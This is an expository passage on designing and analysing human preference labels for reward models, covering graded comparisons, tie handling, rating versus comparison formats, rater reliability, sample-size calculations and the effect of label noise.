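In a graded comparison, raters also say how much better the preferred response is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters choose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" for either response, or declare that neither was valid. They left out a tie option so that raters would look closely at small differences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered information about them, used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

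Raters can also score each response separately, for example from 1 to 5, and the developer can turn the scores into pairs. If A gets a 4 and B a 3, A counts as the preferred response. Finally, raters can rank several responses. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had them rank four to nine responses per prompt in 2022. Pairs remain more common, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because they are simple and fit models of choice such as Bradley–Terry. Some projects collect more than one format. The dataset in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has both 1-to-5 ratings and strong or weak preferences for answers to open-ended prompts.

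### From an answer to a loss

For a plain choice, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The same loss works for a ranking, because a ranking of k responses implies k(k − 1)/2 choices. Four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. These pairs are not independent, since a rater who misreads one of nine responses can spoil all eight pairs that contain it. OpenAI's researchers found that their reward model overfitted when they scattered the pairs from one ranking through the training data, so they kept each ranking's pairs together.

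The developer can train the reward model to predict ratings directly, without converting them to pairs, and use the squared error as the loss. Bansal and colleagues rescaled their seven-point ratings to run from 0 to 1, so a 5 became 0.67, and trained a model to predict the rescaled ratings.

Graded comparisons contain a direction and a strength, and the plain loss uses only the direction. Two simple changes bring in the strength, written here as m, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

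margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(Δ)

With the margin loss, which Meta introduced for its Llama 2 models, the chosen response must outscore the rejected one by a larger margin when the rater's preference was stronger. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, in which a "much better" label has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes another weighting, with weights of 1, 3 and 10.

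Wang and colleagues worked out the losses for several cases, including these:

| Score gap Δ | Rater's label | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | Much better | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the third row, the reward model has the right order but too small a lead. The margin loss is higher than 1.31, the plain loss for getting the order wrong by the same amount. Wang and colleagues worry that this penalty could push the model away from correct predictions. A supporter of margins could answer that the small lead is itself a mistake, since the rater saw a large difference. The scaled loss gives the order more weight when the preference is strong, but sets no target for the lead.

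Both formulas require the developer to choose a number for "much better". So does a third approach, which converts the strength label into a probability, such as 95% for the strongest label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the values from the labels, using ordinal regression. Its model divides the line of possible score differences into intervals, one for each possible answer, and learns the boundaries during training. The probability that the rater's answer falls below a boundary t is σ(t − Δ), where Δ is now A's score minus B's.

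Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A leads by 1. The model then predicts "A much better" with probability 12%, "A better" with 26%, "A slightly better" with 24% and a tie with 20%, leaving 18% for the three answers that favour B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's answer. The model uses the same idea as the Thurstone model that Langsford and colleagues fitted to sentences, but it has more thresholds and only one set of them for all raters. Afsharrad and colleagues also had to penalize large thresholds, because scores and thresholds could otherwise grow together without limit.

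### What to do with ties

The plain loss has no place for a tie, so many developers, including Bansal and colleagues, drop tied pairs before training. Another simple option is to count a tie as half a choice for each side:

tie loss = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

This loss is lowest when the two scores are equal and rises as they move apart in either direction. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the same half-and-half rule in chatbot rankings, along with two older models that give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a rater calls a tie when the difference is too small to notice:

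P(A chosen) = σ(Δ − c), P(B chosen) = σ(−Δ − c)

The rest of the probability goes to a tie. The formula for choosing A leads to the margin loss, with the tie threshold c as the margin. In Davidson's 1970 model, ties also become more likely as the scores get closer, but they reduce the probabilities of A and B by the same proportion, so the odds of A against B stay the same. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both models for training a language model directly on preferences.

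The treatment of ties affects the estimated score gap. Suppose 40 of 100 raters choose A, 20 choose B and 40 call a tie. Dropping the ties gives A two thirds of the votes and a best-fitting gap of 0.69. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option gives A 60% and a gap of 0.41. The Rao–Kupper model gives 0.49. The Davidson model preserves the two-to-one odds, so for a single pair it gives the same 0.69 as dropping the ties. It has an advantage only when fitted to many pairs, where frequent ties help identify which scores are close.

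Dropping ties discards evidence that two things are similar. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The more evenly matched two models were, the more often people called a tie (a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the size of the lead). Among the closest models, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Counting ties reduced the estimated leads, especially small ones. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also finds that ignoring ties biases the estimated strength of preference, though it calls for more human-labelled data that includes ties.

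HelpSteer2 gave raters no tie option, but when Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair, 22% of the averages still rounded to zero, typically because raters had split between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better". They excluded those pairs from training. Treating them as ties would have been a mistake, since no rater had said the responses were equal. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also distinguishes ties, which express indifference, from disagreement, where each rater may have a clear preference.

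When raters can call a tie, much of their disagreement is also about whether to call one. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the answers of trained in-house raters and members of the public on 209 response pairs. The two groups gave the same answer for 70% of the pairs and opposite answers for only 4.5%, so in about a quarter of cases one group called a tie and the other didn't. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs, and in 63% of their disagreements one rater called a tie and another chose a response. Some of this is probably because raters differ in how readily they call a tie, just as raters of sentences differ in how readily they say "yes". Instructions can reduce this difference. Raters in *HREF* (2024), who could call a tie when two responses were indistinguishable in quality, did so only 4.9% of the time, compared with 31% in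 the human data of Bansal and colleagues. The materials differed too, so the gap can't all be attributed to the wording.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

In 2023 Bansal and colleagues collected separate ratings and comparisons of the same responses from people and from the model GPT-3.5-Turbo. They reported that the two formats disagreed in roughly 60% of cases. For 500 pairs judged by people, the ratings and the comparison matched 40.6% of the time.

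That figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, which is to be expected when two decent responses both get a 5 out of 7. The two formats favoured opposite responses in only 14.2%. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons works out to about 63% from their figures. The samples aren't identical, but much of the inconsistency between formats could be ordinary inconsistency between judgments.

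Some of the disagreement between ratings and choices may come from what raters attend to. Bansal and colleagues describe cases in which, under one feedback format, raters rewarded a response for being dense, and under the other they penalized it for the same quality. The direction varies across their examples, so they don't establish a general bias.

HelpSteer2 offers a cleaner comparison of ratings and choices because raters scored both responses to a prompt and then chose between them. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. In 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, raters still consistently preferred one response, so the choices recorded differences too small to show on the five-point scale. Because the ratings came first, raters may have tried to keep their choices consistent with them, which would make the two formats look more alike than they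 are.

In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a language model both score and compare the same items from robot videos. The scores and comparisons gave opposite orders for 20.15% of pairs. The researchers trusted the comparisons, which matched expert judgments better, and changed the scores as little as possible to fit them. For example, suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The scores for the middle two contradict the ranking, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds it to 3. This removes the contradiction but gives the two videos equal scores, and the corrected scores can only be as good as the comparisons.

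The choice of format also affects how good a trained model appears to be. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared these picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's picks 39.2%, and randomly chosen responses 33.9%. When people rated the responses instead, the comparison-trained model lost its advantage, and the gains over random choice were 4.3 and 5 percentage points. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

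### Which format is more consistent?

The most detailed recent comparison of the two formats used paintings rather than model responses. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, and gave each group 50 paintings. The experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

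The experts agreed more when they compared than when they rated. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group consensus at between 0.777 and 0.923 for comparisons, and between 0.714 and 0.870 for ratings. One reason is that the experts used the rating scale differently. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave extreme scores (1 or 5) only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. The experts also differed in how often they called ties in comparisons, with some never doing so and others doing so for up to 25.7% of pairs. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

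Each expert compared each painting about 24 times on each quality but rated it only once, so the comparisons provided much more data. Zhao and colleagues therefore also converted the ratings into pairs and measured agreement on individual pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the direct comparisons and 28.7% of the pairs derived from ratings. Practice may have contributed to the higher agreement on direct comparisons, because the experts had already rated the paintings. The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time, compared with 7 hours for the ratings.

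Other studies found a smaller advantage for forced choice, or none. In *Rating or comparing?*, Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu (2026) had 36 people judge how expected the outcomes were in 58 videos of falling objects. Likert ratings and forced choices were about equally reliable, and the choices separated expected from unexpected outcomes only slightly better. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five raters judge computer-generated videos. The raters agreed 77% of the time when they marked single videos "pass" or "fail", but only 55% of the time when they compared two. The gap remained after correcting for chance agreement (0.49 against 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement).

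The difference may be due to whether raters have a clear standard to apply. A rater can check whether a person in a video has an extra arm without seeing a second video, and two videos that both pass may give little reason to prefer either. A rater asked how good a painting's composition is has no such standard, so seeing a second painting helps. If the same holds for model responses, a developer should use pass or fail for questions such as "Is the stated boiling point correct?" and comparisons for overall helpfulness. None of these studies tested that division on model responses.

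### Do people repeat their preferences?

Agreement between people doesn't show whether one person would give the same label again, and few studies have tested this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people answered comparisons based on questions from their own ChatGPT histories, each between a response that drew on personal memories and one that didn't. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 judgments without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) they had originally rated "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) they had rated "slightly better".

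The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish it. If the judgments were independent, the plausible range would be about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and 41% to 74% for slight ones. The real uncertainty is greater because only ten people made all the judgments. The 58.6% also can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss, because a rater who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, although that is a much smaller change than reversing the preference.

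Because of this result, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left the slight preferences out of its main analysis, which reduced the data from 673 preferences to 291. The result came from only 29 repeated judgments, which is little evidence for discarding more than half the data. A developer could keep the slight preferences but give them less weight, as the scaled loss does.

Painting experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues were more consistent when they judged the same pairs again. Each expert saw 30 pairs twice, and agreement ranged from 78.3% to 93.3%. But they were specialists, and the repeats came within the same phase, sometimes after only ten other pairs. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) retested raters on model responses after a longer delay and with the order reversed. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases and were never more than one point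 off, but they were rating how similar two responses were, not which was better. No study here has retested enough people on enough response pairs to measure how reliable each strength label is.

### Does recording strength improve the reward model?

Wang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2 by training 70-billion-parameter reward models on about 6,800 response pairs. They scored the models on RewardBench, which has nearly 3,000 pairs in which one response is known to be better. The plain loss and the margin loss both reached 91.5%, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings did about as well, with 93.0%.

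The best result came from using both kinds of data. A model that started from the ratings model and continued training on graded comparisons with the scaled loss scored 93.7%. Continuing with pairs derived from the original ratings gave 92.9%, no better than the ratings alone. This fits the idea that the comparisons recorded differences the ratings missed, while the derived pairs only repeated what the model had already learned.

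These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues chose which versions of each model to report partly by RewardBench score, which tends to exaggerate such differences. The effect nearly disappeared when they trained language models directly on the preferences. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, models trained with the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, with uncertainties of nearly three points either way.

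Afsharrad and colleagues tried more combinations, using three smaller base models, two HelpSteer datasets and two benchmarks. Among the three formulas with fixed values, the scaled loss was best in five of the twelve combinations, the margin loss in four and the probability version in three. Learned thresholds beat all three in seven of the twelve. So no fixed formula is reliably best, and learning the values is a reasonable default but isn't guaranteed to improve results.

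The main comparison didn't include the plain loss, which is needed to tell whether strength helps at all. A separate test with one base model and HelpSteer2 did include it. In that test, the plain loss led to 433 errors on RewardBench and the learned thresholds led to 282, or 35% fewer. Measured in score, the errors were also 87% smaller on average, but part of that may reflect a change in the scale of the scores, because the penalty on large thresholds also holds the scores down.

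Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, went further and combined the margin with an adjustment for each prompt:

loss = −log σ((Δ − margin) / q)

Here q is a number between ½ and 2 that a small network predicts from the prompt. A large q softens the penalty for missing the margin, which makes sense if people find the prompt hard to judge. The training also corrects for response length. A reward model preferred an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way to one trained with the plain loss in 68% of comparisons on one set of HelpSteer3 prompts and 65% on another. Since three things changed at once, we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from using strength of preference.

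One obstacle is that raters don't all mean the same thing by "much better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 graded comparisons through two companies. Raters from one company most often answered "better" for one response or the other, while the second company's labels clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their raters differently, but the second company's prompts, which were not in English, may also have been easier and produced more similar responses.

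A fixed margin would build such a difference into the reward model. Afsharrad and colleagues found that learned thresholds still worked well when all the labels were shifted by one level, because the thresholds could shift too. But a single set of thresholds can't adjust separately to two groups with different habits. The natural remedy would be to learn separate thresholds for each company, or for each rater with enough labels. This has worked for "equally acceptable" answers about sentences, but these studies didn't try it on preference data.

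### What comparisons leave out

A comparison doesn't show whether either response is good, and even with a strength label it doesn't show how much the prompt matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two models tested on three prompts. The first avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second has slightly better style on the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, though most people would rather have the first. They prove that no training method that uses only choices between responses to the same prompt can always find the best model, because those choices don't show how to weigh one prompt against another.

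They propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The reward model is then trained, using squared error, to make the difference between the two responses' scores match that amount. They collected amounts for more than 25,000 response pairs from five raters, who reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices.

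The model trained on amounts of money was almost certain to have some advantage, since it was the only one trained that way. The method also assumes that an improvement worth $5 is five times as valuable as one worth $1. People rating sentences failed a test of that kind of judgment. They may judge ratios better with money because it has a true zero and they use it every day. But nobody actually paid, and Whitfill and Slocum didn't test whether the ratios held.

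Ordinary ratings also provide a fixed standard, which comparisons lack. The ratings model trained on HelpSteer2 gave scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The best comparison-trained model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ratings for filtering training data, where the developer wants to discard everything below a set quality, and comparison-trained models for RLHF, where the order of responses to the same prompt matters more.

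Ratings also require fewer judgments when there are many responses. Ten responses to one prompt require ten ratings but make 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds one rating or up to ten comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings and a few ratings to fix the scale. They chose at most two paintings for each of the scores 2, 3 and 4, using only paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and held them near those scores while fitting the rest. Two statistical methods then gave nearly the same scores. Without these reference paintings, the methods still ordered the paintings similarly, but their scores differed much more.

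### Choosing a format by purpose

To train a reward model that ranks responses to the same prompt, a developer should collect graded comparisons, which record both which response a rater prefers and how strongly. On the HelpSteer data, the strength labels sometimes helped, but the size of the gain was unpredictable. The developer should first train with the plain loss as a baseline, then try the scaled loss or learned thresholds, and keep the strength labels only if they improve results on held-out human judgments. Margins copied from another project are unlikely to work well, because their values depend on how that project's raters used the labels.

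Ratings are the better choice for filtering data, setting a minimum standard or tracking quality over time. A factual or safety requirement with a clear standard should have its own pass-or-fail question, though this recommendation rests mainly on the results from video. If the budget allows, raters can score both responses and then compare them, as they did for HelpSteer2. That combination produced the best reward model in the only direct test on matched response data described here.

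A tie option is worth including if the developer has planned how to use the ties. The instructions should define a tie narrowly, and the training data should keep a rater's judgment that two responses are equal separate from a split vote between raters. Rankings suit short responses that a rater can keep in mind at once. When some mistakes matter far more than others, the developer also needs a judgment of importance, in money or on a simple scale, because collecting more choices between A and B won't provide it.

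## How many judgments a reliable answer takes

A researcher who asks whether people prefer one sentence to another needs enough judgments of that pair to rule out chance. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so its developer can tolerate many random errors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that developers differ strikingly in how they make decisions such as how many raters to use, and often give no reason. A sensible number depends on how small a difference matters and on whether the labels are for settling one comparison, training a model or testing a model.

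### Raters needed in each format

Almeida and Sprouse estimated the power of the four standard formats by resampling real judgments. They took about 50 contrasts from the syntax literature, mostly from the lower half of the range of effect sizes, because any format will detect a very large difference. In each format, 144 people judged the sentences. A computer then drew five of the 144 at random, ran a significance test on their judgments, and did this 1,000 times. If 430 of those tests detected the difference, five raters had 43% power. It did the same for every sample size up to 100.

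These are the approximate numbers of raters that gave 80% power with standard significance tests. By convention, an effect is small if d is between 0.2 and 0.5, medium if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and large if it is above 0.8.

| Format | Small effects | Medium effects | Large effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 30 | 16 | 11 |
| Likert scale | 37 | 17 | 11 |
| Magnitude estimation | 34 | 18 | 11 |
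| Yes–no | 53 | 25 | 16 |

The number of raters needed depends more on the size of the effect than on the format. Switching from a Likert scale to forced choice reduces that number by about a fifth for small effects and not at all for large ones. Forced choice needs at least six raters to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, because five raters with no real preference would still all pick the same option 6.25% of the time. The ranking of formats also depends on the analysis. With Bayesian tests, small effects took between 50 and 58 raters in every format, and the yes–no format no longer ranked last.

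Forced choice detects small effects well because raters compare the sentences directly, whereas the difference between two ratings contains the noise of both. The experiments by Mahowald and colleagues suggest how much of this noise a direct choice removes. In their ratings, 19 of 100 contrasts had a d below 0.5. In their forced-choice data, raters chose the expected sentence no more than 75% of the time for 19 of the same 100 contrasts. If these are largely the same contrasts, a d of 0.5 corresponds to a preference of about 75%. If raters' impressions of the two sentences varied independently, and by as much as the ratings did, a d of 0.5 would produce a preference of only 64%.

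The yes–no format does worst because most answers don't help to separate the two sentences. Suppose raters accept sentence A 95% of the time and sentence B 90% of the time, independently. Only raters who accept one and reject the other help to separate them. About 14 raters in 100 would do so, and about 68% of those would favour A. A researcher would need more than 400 raters to detect the difference reliably. The format does much better when the threshold for acceptance falls between the two sentences, because then most raters accept one and reject the other.

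Almeida and Sprouse point out that low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to the rating instructions, and 50 make a real difference. With 80% power, tests at the 5% level find 40 of the real differences and about 2.5 false ones, so 6% of the findings are false. With 20% power, they find ten real differences and the same 2.5 false ones, so 20% of the findings are false.

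### The sample size for a choice

We can derive the number of choices needed for any strength of preference. Let p be the share of all raters who would choose A, and n the number of choices collected. If there were no preference, the sample share choosing A would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the sample share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5.

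When there is a preference, the observed share varies around p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p))/√n. For 80% of samples to cross the threshold, p has to lie 0.84 of these standard deviations beyond it:

p − 0.5 = 1.96 × 0.5/√n + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))/√n

Solving for n gives

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| Share who prefer A | Choices for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 75% | 29 |
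| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

The number of choices needed roughly quadruples when a preference is half as far from an even split. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large preference dataset, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per labelled pair. At those prices, 29 choices cost $3 to $20, and 783 cost $78 to $548. A developer has no reason to pay to detect a 55% preference if finding one would not change anything they do.

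The formula is slightly wrong for small samples because it ignores the fact that the number of choices favouring A must be a whole number. With ten choices, at least nine must agree to reach significance, and a true 90% preference achieves that only 74% of the time. With 12 choices, ten are enough, and power rises to 89%. Ties also increase the number of raters needed. If 40% of raters answer "equal" and the researcher leaves those answers out, 194 usable choices require about 324 raters.

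A more serious problem is that the formula assumes independent judgments. It requires 47 choices at a 70% preference, yet Mahowald and colleagues calculated that their forced-choice experiment, with 201 raters, had only about 80% power at that strength. They tested whether the preference would hold for new sentences as well as new raters, using 12 sentence pairs for each contrast. If a preference is strong in some pairs and absent in others, adding raters makes the results for those 12 pairs more precise but reveals little about other sentences.

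The same applies to a developer who asks whether people prefer answers that end with a summary. Two hundred judgments of one pair of answers reveal what people think of that pair. A standard correction estimates how many independent judgments a clustered sample is worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of judgments per prompt and ρ is the correlation between judgments of the same prompt. With ρ = 0.1, 200 judgments spread over ten prompts give only as much information as about 69 independent ones, compared with the full 200 if each judgment is of a different prompt.

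### The five-rater rule

Linguists often want to confirm something they already believe. Mahowald and colleagues designed a very small experiment for this case, called SNAP ("small N acceptability paradigm"). The researcher writes five different sentence pairs that illustrate the contrast and shows each to a different untrained rater, who picks the better sentence. At their suggested five cents per judgment, the experiment costs 25 cents. If all five raters choose the expected sentence, the researcher can be 95% confident that at least 75% of people would.

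Five choices can't support that conclusion by themselves. When n choices all agree, the Wilson interval, a common type of confidence interval, has a lower bound of n/(n + 3.84). That bound is 57% for five choices and doesn't reach 75% until there are 12. The rule needs seven fewer raters because it also uses what linguists already know about published contrasts.

Mahowald and colleagues expressed that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution, set before anyone judges a new contrast, for the share of people who prefer the expected sentence. They fitted it to the shares from their 100 published contrasts and got Beta(5.9, 1.1). The two numbers work roughly like imaginary votes, about six for the expected sentence and one against, and the mean is 5.9/7, or 0.84. Real votes are added to these, so five raters who all choose the expected sentence give Beta(10.9, 1.1), with a mean of 10.9/12,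 or 0.91, and a lower 95% bound of 0.75.

The prior strongly influences these estimates. With a single rater who agrees, the mean is already 0.87 and the lower bound is 0.64. With three who agree, they are 0.89 and 0.70, and with ten, 0.94 and 0.82. Mahowald and colleagues say they chose the 75% threshold somewhat arbitrarily, and they suggest that linguists who work on endangered languages and have few speakers to ask might make do with three.

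They also tried the rule on their own data by repeatedly drawing five judgments of each contrast, all from different raters and sentence pairs. About 54% of the draws were unanimous. For those contrasts, the full experiments showed an average preference of 92%, with a 95% range of 76% to 99%. Only 0.2% of the unanimous draws came from contrasts that leaned the other way in the full experiment, and none of those reversals was statistically significant. The test used the same contrasts as the prior, which explains some of this success. The rule also missed some strong effects. When more than 90% of raters preferred the expected sentence, five raters were unanimous only 77% of the time.

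A split vote means the researcher was wrong to expect unanimity. Mahowald and colleagues recommend looking for a pattern in the pairs that went against expectation and then running a larger experiment. The rule therefore uses a small experiment to find the contrasts that need a larger one. Linguists can't easily identify these contrasts by eye. When five people sorted the 100 contrasts into obvious and non-obvious ones, any two of them agreed on only 68%, on average.

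A researcher should not keep repeating an experiment just to get a unanimous vote, because each repetition adds another chance of getting one even when people disagree. If 75% of people prefer A, five raters will all choose A 24% of the time, but the chance that at least one of three such experiments will be unanimous is 56%.

### Response pairs without an expected winner

The rule doesn't apply to most preference data, because its prior describes contrasts that a linguist had already judged clear enough to publish. A developer who samples two responses from the same model usually doesn't know in advance which is better, and many of the pairs will be close in quality. A prior for such pairs has to favor neither response.

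A Beta(2, 2) prior, for example, is equivalent to two imaginary votes for each response. If five raters all choose the same response, the distribution becomes Beta(7, 2), with a mean of about 0.78 and a lower bound of about 0.53. The chance that fewer than three quarters of people prefer that response is still 37%. With this prior, 15 raters would have to agree unanimously to raise the lower bound to 0.75.

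The linguist also predicts the winner in advance, so a unanimous vote for the other sentence counts as a failure. Without a prediction, a unanimous vote for either sentence looks like a clear preference. If five people judged each of 10,000 pairs on which the public is evenly divided, about 625 pairs would get a unanimous vote by chance.

The Beta(2, 2) prior is an assumption. A developer can replace it with a measured prior by collecting perhaps 20 labels on each of a few hundred typical pairs and fitting a distribution to the shares, as Mahowald and colleagues did for sentences. A developer has some reason to expect a particular result when a pair is built to have a winner, for example by taking a good answer about boiling water on Everest and changing only the temperature to a wrong one. Even then, the prior should come from other pairs with planted errors, since raters may not notice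 a false number as easily as a bad sentence.

### More labels per pair or more pairs?

For training, the choice is how to divide a fixed budget. Twelve thousand labels can cover 12,000 pairs once or 4,000 pairs three times, with the majority deciding. If each label is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority of three labels is right 84% of the time if each label is 75% accurate, but only 65% of the time if each is 60% accurate. Repeating labels therefore helps least on the closest pairs, which have the least reliable labels. Getting the majority right 95% of the time takes nine labels per pair at 75% accuracy and about 65 labels per pair at 60% accuracy.

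These accuracies are realistic for general preference data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites an agreement rate of 63% between researchers and raters for HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. If two people are each independently right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 63% agreement implies an accuracy of about 75%. Wu's own raters matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which would put the raters' accuracy at about 62% if the labels are 75% accurate. These estimates assume that each pair has a right answer and that all pairs are equally hard. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a more realistic model, in which accuracy depends on both the rater's ability and the distance between the two responses.

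At 75% accuracy, single labels yield 9,000 correct labels and 3,000 wrong ones. Majority votes yield 3,375 correct and 625 wrong. The second set is cleaner, but the first covers three times as many prompts. A standard approximation from learning theory puts the two on the same footing:

equivalent number of perfect labels = N(2p − 1)²

Here N is the number of pairs and 2p − 1 is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones. The formula assumes that errors are random, and it suits a model that learns broad patterns from many pairs that each reveal only a little. The developer can also keep all three votes instead of reducing them to a majority. In the same approximation, the full set of votes is worth 3N(2p − 1)² / (1 + 2(2p − 1)²).

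| Accuracy of one label | 12,000 pairs, one label | 4,000 pairs, majority of three | 4,000 pairs, all three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3,000 | 1,890 | 2,000 |
| 60% | 480 | 350 | 440 |

By this measure, more pairs are better in both rows. When labels are poor, repeating them is only slightly worse, provided the developer keeps the separate votes. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss still works, because the developer can apply it to each vote, and a two-to-one split then pulls the scores towards a 67% preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on vote shares like this. It could use only pairs with at least two labels, which left a much smaller subset of one of its datasets.

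Majority voting makes the labels more consistent, but it also exaggerates the gap between scores. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 1.10. When each label is the majority vote of three raters, A wins 84% of the time, and a reward model trained on those labels learns a gap of 1.69. For a 60% preference, the gap grows from 0.41 to 0.61. In both cases, the model overstates the strength of the preference by about half.

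Khetan and Lipton (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a similar conclusion about repeated labels more rigorously, by proving that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times if raters' accuracy exceeds a threshold. They also showed how to estimate each rater's accuracy without repeated labels. A model trained on everyone's labels predicts the answer for each example, and the labels of raters who often disagree with its predictions get less weight when the model is trained again. They tested the method on images, using simulated errors on one dataset and real crowdsourced labels on another.

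Other studies have found uses for repeated labels. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) proposed spending most of the budget on single labels, training a model on them, and spending the rest on relabelling the examples that the model identifies as most likely to be mislabelled. On language tasks, with the same budget of 12,000 labels as the example above, this did as well as majority voting or better. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of people marking objects in images, repeated labels were worthwhile only with training methods that used each person's label separately. On one dataset, adding images soon stopped improving performance, which left more room for repeated labels to help.

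None of these studies compared reward models trained on single and repeated preference labels at an equal budget, so the advice to prefer more pairs is still an inference. Neither labeling more pairs nor collecting more labels per pair corrects a mistake that most raters share. If 60% of raters choose the long Everest answer because they don't notice the wrong temperature, a majority of three raters will choose it 65% of the time.

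### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. With 10% reversed, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. A model with 86 million parameters lost half of that gap when 16% of the labels were reversed, and one with 2 billion lost half at 33%.

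Random reversals should have this effect. If a share p of raters prefer A and a fraction f of labels are reversed, A wins with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

With p = 75% and f = 20%, A still wins 65% of the time. The best-fitting gap falls from 1.10 to 0.62, but A stays ahead, and accuracy depends only on which response is ahead. With enough data, the order stays correct at any random error rate below 50%. With limited data, smaller gaps are harder to detect, and some pairs end up in the wrong order.

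The damage appeared when Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, with a model trained on the original labels as the judge. As the share of reversed labels rose, the selected responses beat random ones by less, and at 50% they were no better. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This would happen with any scores, because the maximum of 64 is usually higher than the maximum of two. The correlation between score and response length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed.

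Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by score gap. Reversing the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu takes this as a warning, since people are most likely to err on close pairs. But the experiment reversed *every* label among the close pairs, whereas raters who can't decide would be wrong only about half the time, and their labels would partly cancel.

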